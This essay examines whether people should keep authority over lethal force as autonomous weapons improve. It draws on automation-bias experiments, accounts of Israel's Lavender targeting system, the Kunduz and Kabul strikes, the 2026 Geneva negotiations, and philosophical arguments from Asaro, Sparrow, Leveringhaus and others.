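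Each participant played a drone operator. Eight pictures flashed up for less than a second each, with a symbol that marked the people in them as enemies or allies. One picture then returned without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it showed enemies or allies and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change the decision. The researchers had told participants that the robot could be wrong. They had also shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously.

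When the robot disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision (about two-thirds of the time, according to the researchers' university). Their initial decisions were right about 70% of the time, but after the robot's advice their accuracy fell to near 50%, which is what guessing would achieve. They also became more confident when the robot happened to agree with them.

Participants had some reason to defer. They had seen the symbol only for a moment and could no longer check it, so a second opinion from an adviser who might remember it better was worth something. But they were wrong to give that opinion so much weight when they had no way to judge the adviser's reliability. The result is therefore most relevant to supervisors who have no evidence of their own. An operator with live video of the target might keep to her own judgment more often.

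In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had military cadets play drone operators. The cadets decided whether to attack based on whether enemies were present and whether the attack might harm others. Some trials posed a moral conflict between these considerations, and two other kinds of trial did not. The cadets did one block of trials without AI, one with an AI that favoured attacking and one with an AI that favoured restraint.

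The AI's advice influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult trials. The cadets also said they felt less responsible when they worked with either AI, even the cautious one. But an indirect measure of whether people feel they are causing an outcome went up in the difficult trials. The responsibility the cadets reported therefore seems to have changed more than their basic sense of acting.

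An officer who feels less responsible is still just as responsible, but she may check less carefully. The experiment measured participants' feelings and choices, but not how long they would keep checking over months of work.

Experience with AI seems to affect how much people trust its advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public, so an army can't assume that a short course will have the same effect on its operators.

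Evidence from real units suggests that training and habits matter too. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Patriot air-defence system with the US Navy's Aegis. The Army built Patriot to work largely automatically and its crews learned to trust it, while the Navy gave its crews more control. But a crew with more control can also introduce errors. On the *Vincennes*, Aegis correctly showed the Iranian airliner climbing, yet members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

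None of the experiments can measure how often soldiers approve wrong targets in war. Nobody dies in a simulation, and no commander is waiting for the answer. Real danger might make people defer more or check more carefully. Random advice is also a poor model of a working system. If software is wrong once in 200 proposals, an operator who checks 50 a day will encounter an error about every four days. She may stop looking carefully long before she has any reason to distrust the software, and an hour-long experiment won't show that.

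Armies could test whether officers who supervise machines still decide. Airport security systems sometimes project a fake bomb onto an X-ray image to test whether the screener notices. An army could mix known false targets into the proposals that its officers review, add a safeguard to prevent anyone from attacking those targets, and count how many the officers reject. It could also record how long the officers look at each proposal.

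### Twenty seconds for each target

The best-known account of how officers checked targets generated by AI in a war is *'Lavender'* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, who described a system called Lavender that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023.

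One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. In a passage quoted in an opinion article on Formosa Deportiva, he said he felt he contributed nothing except "a stamp of approval". Officers told Abraham they mostly checked whether the target was a man. They also said the army had manually checked a few hundred of Lavender's names, found about 90% of them right, and then let officers rely on the list.

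The Israeli military denied much of this. It told the journalists that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether somebody is one. It described the system in question as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful.

The 10% error rate comes from the anonymous officers. The military's published reply doesn't accept it, although Formosa Deportiva's article says the military conceded it. Even on the officers' account, the figure describes a sample of names on a list, so it doesn't measure what share of the people killed were civilians.

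The two accounts conflict about what the system was for, but their claims about checking are easier to reconcile. An army can require an independent examination of each target and also demand so many targets that nobody has time for one. Checking 60 targets takes an officer 20 minutes at 20 seconds each, but ten hours at ten minutes each. Without records of how long officers spent on each target and how often they rejected one, outsiders can't tell which account is closer to normal practice.

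If the officers are right, more time by itself wouldn't have helped much. Suppose 100 names in a list of 1,000 are wrong and 95 of those belong to men. An officer who only listens for a man's voice will catch only five of the errors, whether he listens for 20 seconds or an hour. To catch the others, he would have to look at evidence that Lavender hadn't used, such as what the person had been doing that week.

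One soldier trusted the system because it wasn't grieving. "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier," he said. By his account, the machine's lack of anger made people more willing to approve the killing, whereas Arkin had hoped it would spare people whom an angry soldier might kill. People also decided how many civilian deaths to accept. Officers said that early in the war the limit was 15 or 20 for a single junior militant. Someone with plenty of time and a perfect target list would still have approved attacks under that rule.

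### Kunduz and Kabul

People can also fail to control an attack when no AI has picked the target. On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The crew meant to attack a building about 400 metres away that Afghan forces believed the Taliban held.

The US military reported in April 2016 that the crew had taken off early, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites. A communications failure then kept updates from reaching the aircraft. When the crew thought someone had fired a missile at them, they moved further away, which made their sensors less accurate. The coordinates they had received now pointed to an open field, so they looked for a nearby building that fitted the verbal description and picked the hospital.

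The crew had two more chances to find the mistake. When the aircraft came closer, its targeting system pointed to the correct building, but they kept to the one they had chosen by eye. Shortly before firing, they also sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters. Staff there had the list of protected sites, but nobody noticed that the hospital was on it.

The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. Some lost their posts, and others received reprimands, counselling or retraining. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges, because the investigation concluded that nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières considered this inadequate and asked for an independent investigation.

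On 29 August 2021, an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops at the city's airport, and analysts were expecting another attack. They followed a white Toyota for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The analysts apparently mistook his errands, and the water containers he loaded into the car, for preparations for a bombing.

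The Air Force's inspector general blamed mistakes in carrying out the operation, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, but said the child was easy to miss. He did not find any violation of the law. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led US Central Command, said publicly that he was fully responsible. That December, the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone.

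In both cases people had the power to stop the attack, but they didn't understand what they were attacking. The table compares these cases with the accounts of Lavender and the strike on Zaporizhzhia.

| Attack | Did they understand the target? | Time to decide | Could they stop it? | Who answered for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz, 2015 | No, they had the wrong building | Enough to ask questions by radio | Yes | 16 people disciplined, none prosecuted |
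| Kabul, 2021 | No, they misread what they saw | About eight hours of watching | Yes, until launch | A general accepted responsibility, nobody punished |
| Lavender, by the officers' account | Very little | About 20 seconds | Yes, they could reject a name | No public record for most strikes |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | They knew the address and the kind of object | As long as they wanted before launch | No, once the drone was flying | Nobody publicly |

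These cases show that hours of watching and a working radio aren't enough to prevent a mistaken attack. Supervisors may still stop other attacks, which would rarely make the news. Someone at headquarters in the Kunduz case, or a fresh analyst in the Kabul case, might have noticed the mistake if it had been their job to look for reasons not to attack. An AI that compared the hospital's coordinates with the list of protected sites could have done part of that job.

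### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, an operator who had only limited control over it can take most of the blame. She compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

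One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at night with unreliable instruments, and they put the aircraft into a stall from which it never recovered. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, and they had to take over when flying was especially difficult.

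An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking while the computer was driving, and relied on her alone to stay alert through hours when she usually had nothing to do. The driver deserved some blame, but Elish's argument still holds if she took a larger share of it than her share of the control justified.

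Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, finds the same risk in drone swarms that search for survivors after disasters. Their operators may keep formal responsibility while losing any practical chance to interrupt or disagree. Longo traces part of this to how organisations handle compliance. They turn a principle such as human control into a procedure, and the procedure becomes a box on a screen that the operator must tick before the mission can continue, which protects the organisation by recording that somebody agreed.

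The military cases fit Elish's pattern less well. After Kunduz, the military punished people ranging from those involved in the attack up to a general, but after Kabul it punished nobody. An army can protect itself by blaming a junior officer or by calling the deaths a tragic mistake for which no individual deserves punishment, and victims' families have reason to object to either.

Lavender shows how the crumple zone could form. If a court ever found that officers had approved civilians as targets, their superiors could point to the directives that required an independent examination. On paper, only the officers would have broken the rule, even though their superiors had wanted dozens of targets a day. An investigator could guard against this by asking who set the pace of work, what the screen showed, and what happened to officers who rejected many targets.

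### What states agreed in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2026, the convention's group of experts adopted a report that sets out elements a future agreement might contain but leaves open whether the agreement should be binding.

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, examines the definition of such a system as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and attack a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari points out that the components no longer have to form one integrated system. In a network, one sensor may find a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever launcher is free may fire. People may not know beforehand which parts will make up the weapon, which also makes it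 harder for any one person to understand what she is supposed to control.

Delegates argued at length about a sentence containing the phrase "the specific group of targets". According to OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, by a South Korean campaigner who attended, Pakistan feared that the phrase would exempt a weapon that looks for anyone in uniform or carrying a gun. The ICRC and several states wanted "group of specific targets" instead but didn't get it.

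The chair then put a narrower reading on record. According to an automatically generated United Nations transcript, he explained that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have identified the group themselves, for example as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system picks targets within it, the system still counts as autonomous. On this reading, a drone that chooses among propane tanks meets the definition even if its operators only wanted to destroy fuel, because the definition depends on what a system can do, not its purpose. That answers much of Pakistan's concern, though future negotiators may give a chair's statement less weight than the text.

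The group's earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The final report uses the phrase "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" may describe only the judgment, so software could supply the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates to apply "human" to both. OhmyNews reports that Egypt raised a related objection, that a state might claim to comply just by fitting a safety device. China, Brazil, Ireland, Norway and Pakistan preferred the old order, while the United States, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea supported the new one.

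As a partial safeguard, Ireland and Norway secured a sentence that requires people to judge which measures the law demands and to carry them out, whatever form control takes. This puts a duty on people before an attack even if they can't intervene during it. A commander might have to narrow the area a drone can search, for instance, or make sure somebody can stop it if civilians appear.

The text lost other safeguards in the final days. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed, and that Russia and the United States insisted on weakening the text. These words closely match two of the four requirements for control. An operator can hardly understand a weapon she can't predict, and investigators can't link its behaviour to a person without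 a way to trace it. The chair presented the result in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* and stressed that the text still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects.

The ICRC had wanted more even before the cuts. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting all others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank remains a military object, but a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon. The second rule would have barred an autonomous drone from targeting the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia even if the Ukrainian army had been using it. Neither proposal got into the report.

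States already disagree about what they accepted. At the September session, according to the transcript, Türkiye said that the wording on control creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant, direct control of a weapon. Russia told delegates the following week that human control is important but that each state should choose its form. A state with that view could count almost any arrangement as human control, including entering a category of target before launch.

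The convention's review conference met in November to decide what to do with the report. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority. But the conference decides by consensus. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing Swiss radio and television, reports that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement and that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate". On 21 November, the parties agreed instead to "develop" an instrument over two years.

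Anews reports that the experts will also recommend its legal status, and that it could be a binding protocol. The ICRC regretted that states hadn't agreed to start negotiating a legally binding instrument at once. It pointed to a resolution that the UN General Assembly's First Committee had approved the month before, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. In Geneva, unlike in New York, a single state can block a decision.

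## Whether people should keep authority over killing when machines do it better

Suppose years of records had shown that autonomous weapons wrongly kill fewer people than soldiers do in similar attacks under the same rules, and that armies hadn't used the improvement to strike more often. No army has such records, but assuming them separates two kinds of reason for leaving the decision to kill to a person. A reason based on what machines can't yet do no longer applies once they can do it. Other reasons, if they are good ones, would apply even to a machine that never hit the wrong target.

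### What Anthropic objected to

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed over how the military could use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The department wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Excluding those weapons doesn't by itself show that the company thinks a machine should never decide to kill.

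Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected to powering them with today's most advanced AI systems, which he considers too unreliable, and said that the necessary guardrails don't exist yet. He also offered to help the department make the systems more reliable, which suggests he doesn't think such weapons are wrong in themselves. If engineers solved these problems, most of the objections in his statement would no longer apply.

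He gave a more lasting reason in an interview with CBS News, where he put reliability first but then raised a separate "oversight question" about a large army of drones with no human soldiers to decide whom to target. According to Business Today (2026), he explained that soldiers can question or refuse an unlawful order, whereas a single leader could in theory control ten million autonomous drones. Better engineering doesn't answer this worry, because the leader becomes more dangerous as the drones obey more reliably.

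The department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company went to court. A federal appeals court upheld the label two to one on 25 September 2026, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In a separate case that summer, a judge in California had found that the Pentagon illegally punished the company for its criticism. The appeals court said the label depended on what Anthropic does, not why, so its ruling does not settle the moral question.

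### Delegating the authority to kill

The philosopher Peter Asaro, who helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, thinks that nobody can legitimately delegate the authority to take a life to an automated process. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Everyone has a right not to be killed arbitrarily.
2. A killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered it, with enough information, and judged it justified.
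3. An automated process can't consider or judge anything in this sense.
4. So a person has to make the decision each time anyone uses lethal force.

Asaro thinks the person who decides to kill needs training, time to think and good information, and must answer for her choice. In his view, a badly trained officer who confirms targets from a list as fast as they appear is no better than an automaton. The twenty-second checks that Israeli officers described would not meet his requirements either. He accepts that we blame people less when they decide under extreme stress, but he thinks it would be a mistake to turn that excuse into the standard and then say that machines meet it. He would rather spend the research money on helping people decide better.

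The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is more appealing in a courtroom than in war. Many people would object to software that convicted defendants, even if it convicted fewer innocent ones, because a defendant is entitled to have somebody listen to his side. In war, nobody listens to a target's side. A gunner who shells a wood considers whether there are enemy soldiers in it, but doesn't consider any of them individually. If her decision about the wood doesn't satisfy Asaro's principle, the principle rules out much of ordinary artillery. If it does, a commander's decision about the trucks in a district might satisfy it too.

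The principle can also conflict with the right to life, from which it is derived. Suppose a villager's risk of wrongful death is 10 in 10,000 when people choose the targets and 6 in 10,000 when machines do. An army that insisted on human decisions for the sake of her right to life would be raising her risk of being wrongfully killed. She may well value a considered human decision, but presumably less than staying alive.

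### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, brought autonomous weapons before its Human Rights Council in 2013. He came to argue that they violate human dignity, because a machine processes its target as data and the person cannot make even a hopeless appeal for mercy. The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly thinks that it matters how people die in war, including how somebody decided to kill them, as well as whether they die. The Holy See has made dignity central to its case against these weapons in Geneva, and Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

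All three rely on the premise that a machine wrongs the people it selects, enemy soldiers as well as civilians, in a way that a human attacker wouldn't. Partly for this reason, Filler wants commanders to keep the authority to kill. He adds that war presupposes a relationship between adversaries, and he thinks an algorithm turns the enemy's death into an administrative procedure.

It is hard to say what a human attacker adds. The Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, by the defence researcher T. X. Hammes, points out that soldiers have often killed because they were tired, angry or prejudiced. A man shot by a soldier out of racial hatred hardly dies with more dignity than one killed by a drone that mistook him for somebody else. Heller thinks critics idealise soldiers, and adds that many soldiers fire on trained reflex or have learned to see the enemy as less than human.

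The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher objects that people use the word "dignity" too freely. He thinks it should refer to serious wrongs against particular people, such as humiliation or torture. He also thinks it matters little to someone being bombed whether the aircraft has a pilot. Living in fear of air attack is a real harm, but piloted aircraft would cause it too.

Leveringhaus uses the Kosovo war to test the claim that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. NATO pilots there flew at 15,000 feet, dropped their bombs on coordinates they had been given and returned to base. They probably weren't thinking about the value of each life below. He also considers whether killing by machine might be cruel in itself, as burning an enemy to death would be when a bullet would do. But that cruelty comes from what the weapon does to a body, and an autonomous drone can carry the same missile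 as a piloted one. He concludes that either many accepted ways of killing violate dignity, which would support pacifism, or autonomous weapons don't violate it either.

A defender of the dignity argument could accept that bombing from 15,000 feet is also degrading and say that armies shouldn't add another practice like it. That position is consistent, but it gives up the claim that a moral line separates autonomous weapons from other weapons. It also makes the argument harder to use against a machine that kills fewer civilians, because the machine would probably replace another degrading practice rather than a soldier who fights face to face.

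### Respect between enemies

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) tries to identify the basis for arguments about dignity. He accepts that autonomous weapons might one day distinguish lawful from unlawful targets better than people do, at least among ships, tanks and aircraft, but still thinks something would be wrong with using them.

Sparrow starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that we have to treat even an enemy as a person while we try to kill him. Anything we intentionally do to him should be a response to him that he could recognise as one. An infantryman could say to an enemy gunner, "I'm shooting at you because you are shelling us." He couldn't say anything like that to the gunner's daughter, so he may not attack her, even if her death would make the gunner surrender. For Nagel, the rules that protect civilians come from this relation between people. Sparrow suggests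 that the relation seems to be missing when a robot picks the target, because nobody has decided that this person should die.

Sparrow then raises the objection that if the robot is only a tool, the relation Nagel requires holds between the officer who launched it and the people it kills. She doesn't know who they will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away. When a soldier lays a mine, nothing has yet determined whom it will kill. Sparrow concedes that an officer can use such weapons without losing this relation, so the first form of his argument works only if the robot counts as doing the killing.

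Sparrow's remaining argument is about what a way of killing expresses. We condemn mutilating an enemy's corpse because it shows contempt, even though it causes the dead man no pain. Which acts show contempt depends partly on custom. Sparrow thinks that public hostility to autonomous weapons in polls reveals such a custom, and that most people feel setting a robot on someone treats him like vermin. He admits that an argument from custom is weaker than critics of these weapons would like, but considers it strong enough to support a treaty banning them. He compares the effort to ban them to the campaign against chemical weapons, which many people once thought were legitimate.

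Customs can change, though, and some should. Leveringhaus warns against relying on a "yuck factor", since people recoil from harmless things and tolerate terrible ones. The comparison with corpses is also weak because an army gives up almost nothing by leaving the dead alone, while a custom that forbids the more accurate weapon leads to more civilian deaths. Most of those civilians have no reason to care whether the soldiers near them were killed respectfully.

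### The power to refuse

Leveringhaus bases his own argument on the ability of a person at the scene to change his mind, rather than on dignity. Soldiers have often held their fire when ordered to attack, and an army gives up that possibility when it sends an autonomous weapon instead.

Leveringhaus acknowledges that many existing weapons leave little room for second thoughts, although even a bomber pilot has to decide whether to press the button. He also accepts that, because no enemy soldier has a right to be spared, saving enough lives could outweigh the loss of a chance to reconsider. He wants defenders of the machines to prove that the saving is large. He notes that allowing this trade makes his argument weaker than one from dignity, which is supposed to rule out such trades. Allowing it also makes his argument easier to believe.

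To compare people with machines, we would need to know how often soldiers spare people whom machines would kill. Suppose that in 100 attacks people wrongly kill four more civilians than machines would, but spare eight enemy soldiers whom the machines would have killed. If we counted every life equally, and none of the eight went on to kill anyone, the people would have done better than the machines. If they had spared only two, they would have done worse.

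Amodei worries about losing human refusal on a much larger scale, when a government orders a massacre. At the rates in the last example, relying on people would kill 400 more civilians over 10,000 attacks. But if relying on people also removed a 1% chance that a leader uses obedient machines to murder 50,000 people, it would save 500 lives on average. The machines would then cause more deaths overall, even though they were more accurate in every ordinary attack. These figures are invented, and the real benefit of relying on people could be much smaller, because soldiers have carried out many massacres.

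This argument, however, requires that a government need the cooperation of many people, not that a person approve each target. If an army let each officer launch no more than ten drones, launching ten million would take a million willing officers. The limit would be clumsy, and a determined leader might remove it, but it would address the danger of a single leader more directly than having a few hundred people approve targets all day.

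### The moral equality of combatants

In the traditional view, soldiers on both sides of a war have the same right to kill each other, provided they follow the rules, so a conscript in an unjust invasion doesn't commit murder when he shoots a defender. Philosophers call this the *moral equality of combatants*, and some reject it.

Michael Skerker, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins base their objection to autonomous weapons on a kind of contract between soldiers. By serving, a soldier gives up his right not to be attacked and in return gets permission to attack enemy soldiers. They argue that he gives up this right only to other human beings, who can understand what a life is worth. He can't pass his permission on to a robot, which lacks that understanding, so a commander who sends one breaks the contract and disrespects the soldiers it attacks. This differs from the argument that anyone who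 kills should do so for the right reasons, because it depends on what the target has agreed to rather than on the attacker's motives.

The argument depends on the terms of a contract that nobody wrote or signed, and that conscripts never chose to enter. It isn't clear why soldiers would insist on human attackers. A soldier might rather face a machine that reliably recognised surrender than a nineteen-year-old who had just lost a friend. Soldiers also seem to accept whatever weapons are normal in their time, including mines and homing torpedoes, so anyone who enlists in 2030 may expect to face autonomous drones.

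The philosophers could answer that the contract covers who may attack, not which weapons an attacker may use. But that answer works only if the robot counts as an attacker. If Robillard is right that the robot is only a tool, the officer who launches it is using her own permission to attack, as she would with a missile, and she has not broken the contract.

### The price of four deaths

If people wrongly kill 10 civilians in every 100 attacks and machines would wrongly kill 6, an army that keeps the decision with people accepts four extra deaths per 100 attacks, or 400 over a war with 10,000 attacks. Nobody could identify the civilians who would have lived if machines had decided, but someone should be able to explain why keeping the decision with people was worth their deaths.

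The arguments from respect and combatant equality mainly protect enemy soldiers, but the four who die are civilians. If a shopkeeper dies because an army wanted to treat the enemy's infantry with proper respect, she dies for a contract between soldiers that she is not part of. Only avoiding a very serious wrong to the soldiers could justify her death, and they were going to die in the attack anyway.

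Sparrow rejects the comparison of 10 with 6. When innocent lives are at stake, he writes, the standard is arguably perfection. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by saying that other soldiers kill three. We can reasonably expect a soldier to obey the rules perfectly, even though few do, but an army that sends a machine knows that the machine will sometimes break them.

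He is right that 10 deaths don't make 6 acceptable. If both figures are too high, the army shouldn't attack at all. But if it is going to attack, it has to use somebody or something, and a commander who has seen the records knows her soldiers' error rate as well as the machine's. (Simpson and Müller's risk test would also ask whether better sensors could reduce the 6.)

The army might have a better excuse for some of the four extra deaths. Three of the ten deaths caused by soldiers could be murders committed against orders, and the other seven honest mistakes. The machine's six all result from how the army designed and deployed it. Someone who thinks an army has a stronger duty not to kill civilians than to stop its soldiers from murdering them would compare seven deaths with six, and so count only one extra death against keeping soldiers in control. This argument has limits, because commanders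 have a strict duty to prevent murder by their own troops, and the murder victims lose their lives just as the others do.

Civilians would probably choose the machines. Sparrow discusses a similar claim by the historian Brian Williams, that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes on militants to the Pakistani army's more destructive operations. Sparrow replies that this isn't real consent, since an attacker who makes you choose between two dangers has coerced you. That is a good reply to anyone who says the civilians agreed to the attack, but they still prefer one danger to the other, and an army that overrides that preference in the name of human dignity owes them an explanation.

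If people wrongly killed 10 civilians per 100 attacks and machines wrongly killed 9, keeping people in charge would mean one more wrongful death per 100 attacks. That death matters, but so small an increase could be justified if it kept the possibility of mercy or made it harder for a leader to misuse an army. The difference would also be hard to establish. If each attack wrongly kills at most one civilian, researchers would need about 13,500 attacks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10 and 9 at the usual level of significance. They would need about 720 of each kind for 10 and 6, and only about 100 for 10 and 1.

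If the machines wrongly killed only 1 person where humans killed 10, keeping humans in charge would mean nine more wrongful deaths. Someone who believes dignity allows no trade-offs must give the same answer as when the machines killed 9. A few people would, just as a few would refuse to torture one man to save a city. But a ban on torture protects the person who would be tortured, while a ban on the machines leaves civilians in greater danger and the enemy soldier still under attack. Anyone whose answer changes somewhere between 9 and 1 thinks human authority is worth some additional deaths, but not any number of them.

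At 6, respect for enemy soldiers doesn't seem enough to justify the four deaths. The chance that soldiers will refuse orders might be enough if they refuse often, or if a leader with obedient machines poses a large danger. But those benefits are uncertain, and an army may be able to get some of them with fewer deaths.

### Turning down the better weapon

Filler argues that a commander who turns down an autonomous weapon that would spare civilians accepts avoidable deaths, so an army doesn't stay innocent simply by declining to use such weapons. He considers this a case of *dirty hands*, political philosophers' term for situations in which leaders do harm whatever they choose.

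Filler's example is harder than the one with 10 and 6 because his commander is choosing between a familiar human process and a system that is more precise but less proven. Suppose that in tests a machine causes 6 wrongful deaths per 100 attacks, but the real figure might be 20. If the chance of that is one in five, the expected number of wrongful deaths is 8.8 (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 20), which is still fewer than 10. If the chance is one in three, the expected number rises to about 10.7, and the commander should wait. The break-even chance is two in seven. Declining a weapon because it might be worse than it looks is therefore different from declining it because it is a machine, though an officer who dislikes the machine may exaggerate the chance that the tests are wrong.

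Filler can insist on both human authority and better weapons because he places that authority higher in the chain of command than Asaro does. He thinks a commander who delegates only the execution of an attack keeps her authority. If he is right, people may be able to keep authority without any additional deaths, because the four additional deaths occur only if a person has to decide on each target.

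Hammes argues in an Atlantic Council essay that democracies have a moral duty to field autonomous weapons, largely because an army that refuses them might lose a war and many of its own people. He is thinking of battles with hundreds or thousands of drones in the air, too many for pilots to fly. He makes an exception for cases where the US military spent days or weeks following one suspect and could consult analysts and lawyers. He thinks it was right to leave that decision to people, and still would be today. He gives no figures for either kind of war.

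### Letting machines block an attack

One compromise lets a machine veto an attack but never start one. A person picks the target, the machine checks it, and the attack goes ahead only if both approve. Arkin's ethical governor could work this way if a person proposed the strikes.

Letting a machine block attacks that people have chosen might save more lives than handing over the decision entirely. If people choose 100 targets and 10 are wrong, a machine that recognises six of the mistakes leaves four wrongful deaths, fewer than the six it would cause by choosing targets itself. This is possible because the machine only has to catch people's mistakes. But if people and machines tend to make the same mistakes, such as taking a farmer's long tool for a rifle, the machine might catch only two of the ten. Eight people would then be wrongly killed, two more than if the machine decided alone, compared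 with four more if people decided alone.

The veto satisfies Asaro, because a person still decides on every killing, and Leveringhaus, because that person can still refuse. But it does little about jamming or speed. Sparrow points out that a weapon that must contact a person before it attacks loses two of the main advantages of autonomy: quick reactions and the ability to fight without a radio link.

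Giving software a veto over strikes can also lead to deaths. If it wrongly blocks a strike on a gun that is shelling a town, the gun keeps firing. The army could let officers override the software, but then an officer acting in anger could override a correct veto. If nobody can override it, an enemy who learns what the software looks for might paint red crosses on his ammunition trucks. Requiring a second officer to agree to each override would be a reasonable compromise when there is time to get that agreement.

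### Letting machines attack only objects

The other compromise allows machines to attack objects but not people, which is close to what the Red Cross proposed in Geneva. It has a practical basis. Sparrow notes that tanks, warships and aircraft have distinctive shapes and heat or radar signatures, and that submarine warfare involves few civilians.

Some hard cases remain. Sparrow mentions old tanks in playgrounds and foreign warships that are only passing through. A ship that has lost its guns and whose whole crew is struggling to keep it afloat is also out of the fight, but it may not look it. Sparrow considers "surrender beacons", which would signal to autonomous weapons that a crew has given up, and thinks they would be more practical for vehicles than for soldiers on foot. They wouldn't help a crew too badly hurt to switch one on.

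Leveringhaus adds that a weapon can endanger people who aren't its targets. An autonomous tank might run over a civilian on its way to a target, and a submarine might misidentify a boat full of refugees as an enemy vessel. The three people in Zaporizhzhia died because of a drone apparently targeting propane tanks. He also asks how anyone would switch off an autonomous submarine somewhere in the ocean after the war had ended.

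This compromise would fully satisfy the principle only if the targeted objects were empty, but tanks and warships have crews. If it is degrading for a machine to choose who dies, it is hard to see why being inside a tank or ship should make a difference. Sparrow's argument about respect applies to a sailor as much as to an infantryman. The rule does prevent software from classifying human bodies as targets, which many people find especially disturbing.

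It also has a cost, on the assumption that machines do better against people too. Divide the 10 and the 6 as follows:

| Who decides | Wrongful deaths in attacks on objects | Wrongful deaths in attacks on people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Machines decide everything | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Machines attack objects, people decide on attacks on people | 1 | 7 | 8 |
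| The same, but a machine can veto attacks on people | 1 | 4 | 5 |

On its own, the compromise about objects halves the extra deaths from keeping people in charge, from four to two. Combined with a veto that catches three of the seven wrong attacks on people, it leads to fewer deaths than using the machines alone. If the veto caught only one, the total would be seven deaths. So an army may be able to keep people in charge of attacks on people without extra deaths, but only if the machine detects things that people miss. Few such attacks should require reactions as fast as those needed for missile defence, though jamming could still make human approval impossible.

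### What the public thinks

In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States about military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports how appropriate they found six uses, on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

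That last use got the least support in every country. Support was also lower everywhere for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones, and it fell most sharply when AI both used lethal force and acted without a person. But Britain was the only country where the average for the autonomous system, 3.89, was below the middle of the scale. In the other eight, people on average leaned slightly or clearly towards finding it appropriate.

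This is a problem for Sparrow's argument, which relies on widespread revulsion. If custom decides what counts as disrespect, and most people can accept a machine that kills enemy soldiers, the custom of seeing such killing as disrespectful may not exist or may be disappearing. But the question's wording probably raised acceptance, because it described a defensive system. Jungherr and colleagues expect that moral opposition would affect people's answers more if the question were about an offensive weapon. People can also find a weapon appropriate overall and still think there is something disrespectful about it.

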